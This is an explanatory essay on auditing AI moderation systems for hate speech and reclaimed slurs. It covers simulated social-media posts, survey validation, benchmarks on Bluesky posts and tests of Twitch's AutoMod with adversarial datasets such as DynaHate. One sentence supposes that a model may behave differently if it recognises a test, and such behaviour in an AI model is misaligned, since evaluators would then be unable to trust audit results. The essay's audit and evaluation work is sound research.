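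Some users also disguise their words to get past filters, writing "b1tch" or using a dog emoji instead of "bitch". An auditor who tests only ordinary spellings could conclude that a system catches nearly all sexist abuse when it misses most of what determined abusers post. In a video, a speaker's tone or a friend's laughter can show that an insult is a joke, and a slur may be audible but absent from the caption. Davidson's screenshots cannot test how a system handles disguised words or video.

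Auditors could try to supply the missing context by simulating a whole community. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum modelled on one from Voat, a Reddit-like site. Its users were language model agents with invented ages, interests and political views. The researchers chose an uncensored model so that the agents could be hostile. They ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each time, and compared it with 30 periods of the same length on the real forum.

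The simulation came fairly close to the real forum's average toxicity, at 0.143 against 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it overstated the toxicity of opening posts and understated that of comments. Opening posts averaged 0.116, almost four times the real figure of 0.031. Comments averaged 0.161, below the real forum's interval of 0.189 to 0.205. An auditor who checked only the overall average would miss both errors.

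The errors could mislead an audit because only comments reply to earlier messages. A hostile comment may be a reply to a racist, and a moderation system that reads the whole thread can take that into account. If an auditor draws toxic texts from the simulated forum, too many will be opening posts, so the audit won't adequately test how the system handles hostile replies.

The forum also had fewer lasting relationships than Voat, with 5.9% of connected pairs of users interacting more than once, compared with 8.7% on Voat. The agents had no memory and saw at most three earlier items when they opened a thread, which plausibly made friendships and feuds rarer. Hostility also depended on how the researchers described the agents. In a smaller test, more neutral descriptions cut average toxicity by 47%. An auditor who uses such a forum therefore partly decides how toxic it will be, and would have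 to check the result against a real community.

### How often each feature occurs

Even if every simulated post were realistic, the mix of posts could still differ from a platform's. Suppose a model is 14 percentage points more likely to remove a post containing a reclaimed slur when the author is white than when the author is Black, and the author's race doesn't affect its decisions on other posts. In a corpus like Davidson's, where one post in seven contains the slur, the average effect of the author's race is 14 × 1/7 = 2 points. On a platform where one post in 1,000 contains it, the average is 14 × 1/1,000 = 0.014 points.

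The 14-point effect matters to people who use the word, and the 0.014-point effect matters to a platform measuring how much a poster's race changes removals overall. The 2-point effect applies only to the experiment, because no real platform has a reclaimed slur in one of every seven posts.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), describe how to replace an experiment's frequencies with real ones. In the simplest case, the auditor gives each post this weight:

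weight = share of such posts on the platform ÷ share of such posts in the experiment

In the example, a post with the reclaimed slur gets a weight of (1/1,000) ÷ (1/7) = 0.007, and every other post gets (999/1,000) ÷ (6/7), or about 1.17. The weighted average effect is then 0.014 points. If the model chooses between two posts, as in Davidson's experiment, the weights have to reflect how often each pair of posts would occur, because the choice depends on both.

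Reweighting changes the average effect only if the effect varies with other features that are unrealistically common or rare in the simulated posts. If the author's race shifted every decision by 2 points, whatever the post said, the average would be 2 points on any platform. An auditor should first look for interactions, such as the one between the use of a slur and the author's race, and then find real frequencies for the features involved.

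An experiment on American elections shows how much this can matter. Respondents chose between invented candidates for Congress, and being a woman appeared to make almost no difference on average. But the researchers had made every political position equally common, so two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights. Only three of 296 real Republican legislators fitted that description. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the results to match the members of a real Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. They also reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018, and found that 88% of the studies made all the values of each feature equally common.

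It is better to include the reclaimed slur more often than it occurs in real posts, estimate how its effect depends on the author, and then reweight the results to match real frequencies. Matching those frequencies from the start would avoid the reweighting, but a test with 7,000 posts would then include only about seven with the slur.

Reweighting costs precision, however, because some observations end up counting far more than others. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size:

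effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Suppose an auditor has 7,000 decisions, split equally among Davidson's seven insult categories (one of which is "none"), and reweights them to match a platform where 90% of posts contain no insult and the other six categories are equally common. The 1,000 decisions on posts without an insult then carry 90% of the weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 1,230.

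The auditor also has to know how often the features occur in real posts. Knowing each feature's frequency separately is sometimes enough, but not if an effect depends on three or more features at once. For example, a model might flag a reclaimed slur from a Black author unless a friend replies warmly. The auditor would then need to know how often the slur and a warm reply occur together. A random sample of posts, like the one in *HateDay*, can provide these frequencies, although a rare combination requires a very large sample. Weighting cannot account for features missing from the experiment, such as disguised spellings or long-running feuds.

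### Whose judgement, and whether people act on it

Davidson judged the models partly by how closely they matched people's answers in a survey. But people may not act the way they answer a survey when the decision has consequences. Swiss naturalisation votes provide an unusually good test of this. Until 2003, some municipalities let voters decide by secret ballot whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Before each vote, a leaflet described the applicants, including their country of origin, education and language skills.

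Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared those votes with survey answers. In 2014 they asked 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities to judge invented applicants, described with closely matching information. They randomly assigned each person to one of five survey designs and estimated how much each characteristic affected rejection.

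The largest effect in the real votes was a penalty of about 15 to 19 percentage points for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, compared with otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The most accurate design, which showed two applicants side by side in a table and let people accept or reject each one, reproduced this penalty almost exactly. Across 21 effects, its estimates differed from the real ones by 2 points on average and 9 at most. When people had to choose one of the two applicants, as Davidson's participants had to choose one of two posts, the average difference was 4 points and the largest was 21.

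The surveys were much worse at predicting how many applicants voters would reject. The most accurate design implied that voters would reject 21%, but they actually rejected 37%. Similarly, a survey about posts could correctly show that people object more to a slur from an outsider, yet give a badly wrong estimate of how many posts they would want a platform to remove.

A survey that looked more like the real vote was not more accurate. One design described a single applicant in a short paragraph, much as the leaflets had, and showed no clear penalty for any country of origin. In that design, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the most accurate design. Hainmueller and colleagues think comparing two applicants made people pay more attention.

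The choice of respondents mattered even more. The researchers gave the same forced-choice survey to students and staff at a university in Zurich. Although these respondents were also from Switzerland, the average error rose to 7 points, the largest error was 28, and the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared. So we should not assume that an American online panel can stand in for the moderators who apply X's policy, or for the Black users whose posts they judge.

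Whose judgement should count depends on the purpose of the audit. If the audit tests whether a model applies X's policy correctly, the benchmark should come from people trained to apply that policy. Members of the group a slur names are better placed to judge whether the model mistakes friendly uses of the slur for abuse. The auditor should choose whose judgement to use before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever group makes the model look best.

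The Swiss study gives some support to surveys as evidence of what people do, but it doesn't validate audits of models. It tested whether people act on their stated preferences, whereas the main worry about a model is that the deployed system receives different information and runs under different settings. Swiss voters had only a short description, so the researchers could put nearly all of the relevant information into the survey. A moderation system may receive, along with the post, the rest of the thread, the account's history and reports from other users. There is also no reason to expect that showing posts in pairs makes a model more attentive, as paired comparisons seem to have done with people. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

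To validate an audit of a model in the same way, researchers would have to compare effects measured on simulated posts with effects on real posts in the deployed system.

### When a difference matters

If a classifier can tell simulated posts from real ones, the two differ, but the difference invalidates an audit only if it affects the decision being audited. For example, an auditor can safely use simulated posts whose words are slightly too long if word length doesn't affect the moderation model's decisions.

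A difference between simulated and real posts may affect a model's decisions and still leave the main result intact. Suppose a model removes 20% of real posts containing a reclaimed slur when the author is Black and 34% when the author is white, and the simulated posts are more polished than the real ones. The table gives three hypothetical ways the model might respond to the polish.

| Effect of polished writing | Removed in simulation, Black author | Removed in simulation, white author | Difference in simulation | Difference in real posts |
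|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 34% | 14 points | 14 points |
| More removals for both groups | 30% | 44% | 14 points | 14 points |
| More removals for Black authors only | 34% | 34% | 0 points | 14 points |

When polish raises the removal rate equally for both groups of authors, the auditor overestimates how many posts the model removes but still measures the effect of the author's race correctly. If polish raises the rate only for Black authors, the auditor finds no effect of race even though there is one on the platform.

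Toxicity and emotion were among the most persistent differences between real and generated posts, and a moderation model is likely to respond to both. The evidence on language is therefore more troubling for hate speech audits than for many other audits. Unrealistic hashtags are probably less harmful, though an auditor would have to test that too.

Simulated posts that people mistake for real ones can still produce a misleading audit. Participants in the Reddit study often mistook generated threads for human ones, but they saw only the threads. If a moderation system also considers whether two users have spoken before, it may treat a generated insult between strangers differently from a real one between friends, even if readers couldn't tell the messages apart.

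### Repeating the manipulation on real posts

The most direct check is to repeat the manipulation on matched real posts. Suppose an auditor finds that a model removes simulated posts with a reclaimed slur more often under a white author's profile. The auditor collects real posts with the same word and matches each to a simulated post with a similar topic, length and position in a thread. The auditor then gives the model every post, real or simulated, twice, once with an invented Black author's profile and once with an invented white author's, keeping the model version, instructions and settings the same.

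Because the auditor still controls the profile, the test on real posts isolates its effect just as the original experiment did. Only the text and the thread around it now come from real people. The auditor then compares the two effects:

gap = (white − Black removal rate on real posts) − (white − Black removal rate on simulated posts)

Suppose a model removes 34% of real posts from one group and 20% from another, and 44% and 30% of the simulated posts. The difference between the groups is 14 points in both cases, so the simulated posts give the right effect even though their removal rates are 10 points too high. If the model instead removed 34% of the simulated posts from each group, the simulation would miss the 14-point difference, and an auditor who had used it to claim that the model treats the two groups alike would have to withdraw that claim.

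A small check can miss an important gap. With 500 independent decisions for each combination of profile and type of post, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 8 points either way. With 5,000, it is about 2.5 points. Submitting the same text under both profiles usually narrows the margin, because much of the variation between texts cancels out. The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap would change the conclusion. Otherwise, they may treat a statistically insignificant result as proof that there is no gap.

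If results differ between real and simulated posts, the auditor can look for the cause by making the real posts more like the simulated ones, one change at a time. A language model could paraphrase the real posts while leaving their threads intact, or the auditor could remove the threads and keep the original wording. If the effect of the author's race changes after paraphrasing, the wording is at least partly responsible. If it changes when the threads are removed, the simulated posts lacked context that the model uses.

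Real posts also have drawbacks. Some reveal who wrote them, which may contradict the invented profile the auditor attaches. A post that begins "As a Black woman" makes little sense under a white man's photograph, but dropping all such posts makes the sample less typical. Posts that are still online have also survived moderation, so the sample may lack many of the posts that the platform's own system judged most severely. Ideally, the platform would also give the auditor the posts it removed.

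A successful check applies only to the model, the manipulation and the kinds of posts it covered. If the auditor then switches to a homophobic slur, or the company releases a new model, the simulated posts need checking again.

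## Real posts from Twitter and Bluesky as test material

Two audits from 2026 used collected posts instead of simulated ones. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang examined how nine systems interpret reclaimed slurs. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared general-purpose models with the moderation system that Bluesky runs.

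### Nine systems and three slurs

Chance and Chang used 300 English texts: 100 with the n-word, 100 with a homophobic slur and 100 with "bitch". The texts came from a corpus that Chance, Pattichis and colleagues introduced in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). Only 146 are tweets collected for the corpus. Another 141 come from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, 11 from a collection of online comments, and 2 from ToxiGen, which a language model generated. The number of tweets varies by slur, from 66 of 100 for the homophobic slur to 28 of 100 for "bitch".

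Chance and colleagues selected texts that an automated classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the corpus doesn't show how often people use these slurs in each way. The researchers recruited 21 annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work on AI. Each annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur in question. The researchers asked them to assume that the text's author belonged to the same community, and to say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither.

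Chance and Chang combined pride and camaraderie into one label, "reclaimed", and counted "neither" as "derogatory". The second step is crude, since some texts used "bitch" for a dog or the homophobic slur for a cigarette, as in British slang. At least five annotators had judged each text, and the majority decided the label. About 59% of the texts were labelled "reclaimed".

The audit covered nine systems. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard). The ninth was Perspective API, an older Google tool that scores text for toxicity and is due to be retired. All nine are now several generations old. Chance and Chang divided the audit into five layers.

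| Layer | What they examined | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How each system's published rules treat reclaimed slurs | LlamaGuard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which should exclude reclaimed slurs |
| Decision | Whether the system's labels match the annotators' | Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, with definitions added, exceeded 59% accuracy |
| Reasoning | How models explain their labels | Explanations about the n-word rarely named the community unless the instructions raised the author's membership |
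| Disparity | How results differ between slurs | Agreement with annotators was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word |
| Steering | Whether added definitions change the results | They helped four systems and made two worse |

Chance and Chang converted the systems' different outputs into two labels, "reclaimed" and "derogatory", so that they could compare them. The general models and Omni-Moderation output these labels directly. The researchers recorded LlamaGuard 3's result as "derogatory" if it classified the text as unsafe, WildGuard's if it classified the text as a harmful request, ShieldGemma's if it gave the text more than a 50% chance of breaking its hate speech policy, and Perspective API's if it scored the text at least 0.7 as an attack on identity.

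These conversions can count a correct decision as an error. For example, if someone greets friends with a reclaimed slur and then threatens to burn down a neighbour's house, the slur is reclaimed but the post is unsafe. WildGuard fared worst, flagging every reclaimed text as a harmful request. Its developers built it to screen what people ask chatbots, and a tweet isn't a request, so this result is little evidence of how well it does that job. But it suggests that a platform shouldn't use WildGuard to moderate posts.

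### Scores by slur

The audit's measures include the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts the system labels "reclaimed" that the annotators also judged to be reclaimed, and recall is the share of texts the annotators judged to be reclaimed that the system labels as such.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

WildGuard's F1 was zero because it identified none of the reclaimed texts. But a high F1 can also be misleading, because a system that labelled every text "reclaimed" would score 0.74, with a precision of 59% and a recall of 100%. Chance and Chang's amendment to ShieldGemma's policy gave it the largest improvement of any system, but its F1 still reached only 0.64.

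Cohen's kappa avoids this problem. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so a system that always gave the same answer would score 0. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Llama 3 had the best score for the n-word, at 0.04, and nearly all the others were negative. Systems built for moderation did not consistently do better. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, but Omni-Moderation did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

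### What the added definitions changed

The basic instructions were only to classify the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. A longer version added definitions of both terms and the assumption that the post's author belonged to the community. With the longer version, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat.

The annotators the models were compared with had assumed from the start that the author was a member, but the basic instructions did not include this information. The longer instructions included it and also added definitions, so the audit cannot show which of the two additions changed the results.

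ShieldGemma received a different addition, a sentence in its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 13 percentage points for reclaimed texts and 6 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were 15 and 13 points, so the model became more lenient with both kinds of text but barely better at telling them apart. Other models' explanations changed similarly, with words from the definitions, such as "identity" and "reclamatory", appearing for both labels.

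### When the annotators disagree with each other

The annotators often disagreed about whether a slur was reclaimed, so the models' near-zero scores for the n-word may not be a clear failure. Chance and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.211 for "bitch", 0.096 for the homophobic slur and −0.025 for the n-word.

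A panel can be more reliable than its members because individual differences partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average judgement of *k* annotators would correlate with that of another panel of the same size:

panel reliability = *k* × alpha ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × alpha)

This gives a reliability of about 0.7 for "bitch", which had nine annotators, about 0.4 for the homophobic slur, which had six, and zero for the n-word. A second panel's majority labels for the n-word might therefore bear no relation to the first panel's, and even an excellent model could not reliably match such labels. The systems' scores fall in the same order as the reliability of the labels, which may explain much of the difference between slurs. The n-word result therefore doesn't establish that the models understand Black users' language less well than other communities'.

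Much of the disagreement comes from missing context. Two readers gave different context labels to a tweet that joked about people wanting "a lemonade moment", because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. In interviews, annotators also described different personal histories with the words. Agreement was higher, though still low, when annotators judged whether a slur was derogatory without assuming anything about the author. Alpha was 0.19 for the n-word, which would give a six-person panel a reliability of almost 0.6. Chance and Chang could have used those labels instead.

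Comparing Perspective API's scores with the share of annotators who wanted a text reported as hate speech gives stronger evidence of a problem. For the n-word, the score differed from that share by an average of 0.14 when annotators imagined the author as an outsider, and by 0.42 when they imagined a member of the community. Perspective API receives only the text, so it gives the same score in both cases.

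### Why GPT-4o did well in one audit and badly in another

In tests with simulated posts, Davidson found that larger models used context much as people did, and *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reported that GPT-4o took the author's race into account when judging reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang found little agreement between GPT-4o and community members, but their study differs from the simulated-post studies in almost every part of its design.

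| | Davidson | Chance and Chang |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Shown by name and face, except for anonymous accounts | Not shown; the longer instructions say the author is a member |
| Task | Choose which of two posts more likely breaks a policy | Label the slur in one text |
| Human judges | 1,854 American adults | 21 community members |
| Material | Simulated posts, tens of thousands of them shown | 300 texts, about half of them tweets |
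| Main comparison | Average effects of features | Agreement on individual texts |

Information about the author is a plausible explanation. GPT-4o did better when the instructions stated the author's group membership, but those instructions also contained definitions. Other studies don't settle the matter. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, by Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, describes a competition on detecting reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. One task provided only the tweet, and another added the author's biography. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* reports no gain from adding a guess about the author's community, but the detector it used for comparison already read the biography, so the result cannot show whether biographies help.

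Identity information is not enough for some models. Dorn and colleagues told older models the author's group, and the models still performed poorly on insiders' posts. Those posts were also partly artificial, so artificial posts do not always lead to favourable results.

The choice between two posts may explain more. A model can correctly rank an outsider's slur as worse than an insider's and still flag both. It would then do well on Davidson's test and badly on Chance and Chang's. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, saw signs of this in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When two posts were equally offensive, its reasoning summaries typically identified both as policy violations before turning to other differences. Nobody has compared GPT-4o's performance on the two tasks using the same texts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

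The judges differed as well. A broad sample of Americans may share a simple rule about who can say the n-word, while people who use or hear it often may distinguish between many more situations. But the community members also answered a different question and saw no profiles, so the evidence doesn't show how much of their disagreement comes from their experience and how much from the task.

Sample size explains less, because with 100 texts per slur, kappa has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. The audit could therefore miss modest agreement with the majority labels, but not strong agreement. Nearly all systems scored below zero on the n-word, but this adds little evidence because they were all tested on the same 100 texts and labels.

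The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. Chance and Chang's kappas measure only agreement on individual texts, and the reasoning models that Davidson tested later could resemble people on average and still often disagree with individual participants on the hardest pairs.

A new experiment could separate two of the explanations using the existing labels. The annotators have already said whether they would want each text reported if its author were a member of the community or an outsider. An auditor could give GPT-4o the same texts with both kinds of author profile, first one at a time and then in pairs. If GPT-4o matched the annotators only when it saw a profile, the lack of information about the author would explain the poor result, but if it matched them only when given pairs, the explanation would be the task. To test the effect of the judges, the auditor would also need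 labels from members of the general public.

### Four samples from Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues studied moderation more broadly. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and often images, and covers pornography, graphic violence, self-harm, threats, intolerance and rudeness, among other things. It has four parts of 1,000 posts each:

- Random posts, drawn evenly from each month between March and December 2025.
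- Moderated posts, which Bluesky had labelled as harmful, balanced across nine categories.
- Near-moderated posts, which resemble the moderated ones but had no label from Bluesky.
- Safe posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities.

Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They found violations in 2.7% of the random posts, 83.7% of the moderated posts, 34.6% of the near-moderated posts and none of the safe posts.

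The researchers searched for posts similar to known violations and excluded any that Bluesky had labelled, so the 34.6% does not mean that Bluesky misses a third of all violations. This selection guarantees that Bluesky's system catches none of the violations in this part of the benchmark, just as it is guaranteed to catch all of them among the posts chosen because it had labelled them. Only the random posts allow a fair comparison of how much each system finds.

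On those posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 when given Bluesky's rules, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Violations are now the positive class, so precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of violations that the system flags.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
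| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

These scores are based on very few violations. A rate of 2.7% means about 27 violating posts, and the recall figures fit a count of 24. Gemini apparently found 16 of those 24 and wrongly flagged 13 other posts. Bluesky's system found three and wrongly flagged none. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap in recall, but the differences between the models are much less certain.

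The higher F1 also doesn't settle which system a platform should prefer, because F1 counts a missed violation and a wrong flag as equally bad. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts from ten months of Bluesky. If Gemini kept making 13 wrong flags per 1,000 posts, it would wrongly flag more than ten million of them. That might be tolerable if a flag only sent the post to a moderator or added a warning, but not if it removed the post.

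The comparison also gives the models an advantage. The models classified each post without its thread and under the published rules, as the researchers did when they labelled the posts. Bluesky's system includes human moderators, who assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats under internal rules that Bluesky doesn't disclose. These moderators may have known about an earlier exchange that made a post acceptable, or may have spent their limited time on more serious cases. The benchmark counts any resulting difference from the researchers' labels as an error by Bluesky.

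When the prompt gave only a short description of each category, models flagged far too many random posts. Adding details about what counts as a violation roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Replacing the rules in the prompt with examples of earlier decisions gave Gemini almost the same F1 (0.59) at nearly three times the cost.

Chance and Chang had found that neither LlamaGuard 3 nor WildGuard could be steered, and the newer LlamaGuard 4 responded only partly. LlamaGuard 4's F1 on random posts was 0.14 with its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's, while the general model it is based on reached 0.44 with Bluesky's rules. ModerationBench doesn't report results for reclaimed slurs, so these scores don't show whether the models handle such posts well.

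### How the sample changes precision

A sample with a higher share of violations than the platform inflates F1 as well as precision. Suppose a system catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of other posts. If half of the posts violate the rules, 95% of its flags are right. If only 100 of 10,000 posts violate them, the system correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so 15% of its flags are right.

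The share of unsafe posts varies this much in real benchmarks. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) pooled the four parts of ModerationBench to test other models in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. After cleaning, 1,105 of the 3,689 posts (30%) were unsafe, about eleven times the rate among random posts. The table shows how the invented system would score at each rate.

| Share of posts that violate the rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
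|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 95% | 90% | 0.92 |
| 30% (pooled ModerationBench) | 89% | 90% | 0.89 |
| 2.7% (random Bluesky posts) | 33% | 90% | 0.49 |
| 1% | 15% | 90% | 0.26 |

A system with an F1 of 0.89 on the pooled posts could thus be wrong in two-thirds of its flags on Bluesky. The calculation assumes that violations and harmless posts are equally hard to judge in every sample. In ModerationBench they probably aren't, because near-moderated posts resemble violations and posts from universities mostly don't. An auditor can use the enriched samples to find which violations a model misses, but needs random posts to estimate how often its flags are right.

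### Scoring a model against divided opinion

The two researchers who labelled ModerationBench agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.813. They had first labelled 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and written shared rules for difficult cases. Chance and colleagues didn't train their annotators this way, because they wanted to avoid biasing them and believed that people in these AI networks already understood why careful annotation matters. The high agreement means that the Bluesky labels are consistent, but users or professional moderators might decide differently.

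Agreement also fell on hard cases. Two researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision when Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 labelled a post differently, and their kappa was only 0.27. In one post, a user wrote crudely that Christ could perform a sexual act on them. Gemma labelled it intolerance and Qwen labelled it rude. One researcher accepted both labels, while the other preferred Gemma's.

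Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, propose scoring models differently when people disagree. They used 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all related to the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. Annotators agreed well on whether a post was political (alpha 0.81) but much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48). For questions with high agreement, the researchers compared the models' answers with the majority label. For the others, they ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the annotators' share.

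The Brier score is the average squared difference between the share of a model's runs that output "yes" and the share of annotators who answered "yes", so lower is better. If three of five annotators call a post intolerant and a model outputs "yes" in all five runs, the squared error for that post is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. On intolerance, the largest versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL did worse than the medium versions, scoring 0.31 against 0.17 for Gemma and 0.20 against 0.12 for Qwen, although the largest versions had matched or beaten the medium ones at recognising political posts.

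On intolerance, the largest Gemma scored worse than 0.25, the worst Brier score a model could get by reporting 50% for every post. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them overconfident. But a moderation system that gives the same answer every time isn't necessarily at fault, because users may reasonably want consistent decisions. The Brier score tests whether a model can predict that people would disagree about a post, which helps a platform choose posts for human review.

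For a model that has to give one answer, an auditor can instead judge it by how often the annotators agree with each other. The auditor compares each annotator with the majority of the others, then compares the model with the same majorities. A model that matches the majority on 58% of texts does about as well as a community member if annotators match it on 60%, but poorly if they match it on 95%.

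## Test messages sent through Twitch's live moderation tool

For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent over 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the software that screens viewers' chat messages for abuse on Twitch, a live video platform. They chose the inputs, as in an experiment on a model, but tested software that real channels use. Majumdar and colleagues could see which posts Bluesky's system had labelled, but couldn't send it their own.

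According to Twitch's guide for developers, AutoMod holds risky messages until a channel moderator approves or denies them. Streamers choose a level from 0 (no filtering) to 4 (the strictest), either for AutoMod as a whole or for each of eight filters, such as misogyny, bullying and swearing.

### How the researchers sent the messages

The researchers set up channels that only they could see and ran three scripts at once. The first posted chat messages through Twitch's API. The second recorded every message that appeared in the chat. The third recorded every message that AutoMod held, along with the category and words that triggered the decision. From December 2024 to January 2025 they sent about 300,000 messages, apparently because they tested many comments under several settings.

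The researchers turned on the four filters that cover discrimination, usually at level 4, and left others, such as those for bullying and swearing, off. A streamer who sets AutoMod as a whole to level 4 gets all eight filters at full strength, so AutoMod might hold some of the messages that passed in the audit.

Some messages appeared in neither record. Most of them contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that a Twitch-wide filter stopped them before they reached AutoMod. Messages went missing even at level 0, so streamers apparently cannot turn that filter off in AutoMod's settings. Two variants of the n-word appeared almost 800 times in the missing messages. A Black streamer whose friends greet each other with the word may be unable to allow it, although the audit didn't test such greetings.

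### What AutoMod stopped

The comments came from four datasets. In the table, "stopped" includes messages caught by the earlier filter.

| Dataset | Source of the messages | Hateful messages stopped | Harmless messages stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | People trying to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | A language model, GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
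| Implicit Hate Corpus | Mostly tweets from hate groups and their followers | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

The widely quoted figure that up to 94% of hateful messages got through comes from messages in the Implicit Hate Corpus, which express hatred through stereotypes, insinuation or coded language, usually without a slur. ToxiGen's messages are similar, and 93% of them got through. With DynaHate, AutoMod stopped hateful and harmless messages equally often, so it did no better than choosing at random.

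The overall figure of 22% depends on how many messages came from each dataset. DynaHate supplied roughly two-fifths of the hateful messages and about three-quarters of those that AutoMod stopped. Weighting the four datasets equally would give 18%. Neither figure estimates how much hate AutoMod catches in real Twitch chats, because the datasets were not chosen to match those chats.

The labels also affect the results. The researchers counted an SBIC post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive, so a post that most but not all found offensive counted as harmless. AutoMod may have been right to stop some of these. A crude post that attacked no particular group could also count as hateful, although a discrimination filter isn't meant to catch it. These problems are unlikely to explain the low detection rate, which fell further when the researchers required fewer annotators to agree.

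To compare types of hate, the researchers sorted messages by target and tested each set with only the matching filter on. They left out the Implicit Hate Corpus, which had too few examples of each type.

| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
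| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |

The disability filter did best of the four on DynaHate and worst on ToxiGen. Its overall score is the lowest because most of the disability messages came from ToxiGen. An auditor who reported only the overall scores could wrongly conclude that Twitch protects disabled people least, when the ranking partly reflects the mix of datasets.

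Raising AutoMod's level barely helped with implicit hate. It stopped 5.3% of messages from the Implicit Hate Corpus at level 1 and 6.4% at level 4.

### Adding slurs to messages that had passed

These results suggest that AutoMod mainly reacts to particular words. A language model checked messages for swear words and found none in 89.8% of those AutoMod had missed, but found some in nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages it had stopped. This is only a correlation, and AutoMod might instead be reacting to anger or threats, which may be more common in messages with swear words.

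The researchers therefore took 110 offensive SBIC posts that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had not stopped. They replaced the name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group and sent the posts again. This time Twitch stopped all 110.

As in Dorn and colleagues' templates, only one term changed, so the slur must have caused the new decisions. Chance cannot explain them, because AutoMod's decisions stayed the same when the researchers sent messages again in a different order. But the test cannot show which part of Twitch's system reacted to the slur, because the earlier filter may have stopped some of the posts before they reached AutoMod.

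AutoMod correctly stopped the hateful post that contained a slur, but it had wrongly let through a post that expressed the same stereotype using an ordinary name for the group. A human moderator might think the version with the slur was worse, but would have reason to remove both.

A second test used harmless messages. Twitch lets streamers block words outright, but its community guidelines allow some otherwise prohibited terms when someone clearly uses them in an empowering or affectionate way. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write empowering, educational or neutral statements around them, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod stopped 89.5% of the statements at level 2 and 98.5% at level 4.

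These percentages apply only to statements built around phrases that the researchers expected to cause trouble. AutoMod stopped between 2% and 9% of ordinary harmless messages on three of the four datasets. The researchers didn't report how AutoMod treated the same statements without the sensitive phrases. That comparison would show how much of the effect came from the phrases, as the slur test did for hateful posts.

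Together, the two tests suggest that level 4 is a poor choice for a streamer worried about implicit hate. Moving from level 2 to level 4 stopped only 0.1 percentage points more of the Implicit Hate Corpus, but 9 points more of the harmless statements. Level 4 might still suit a streamer who mainly wants to keep certain words out of the chat.

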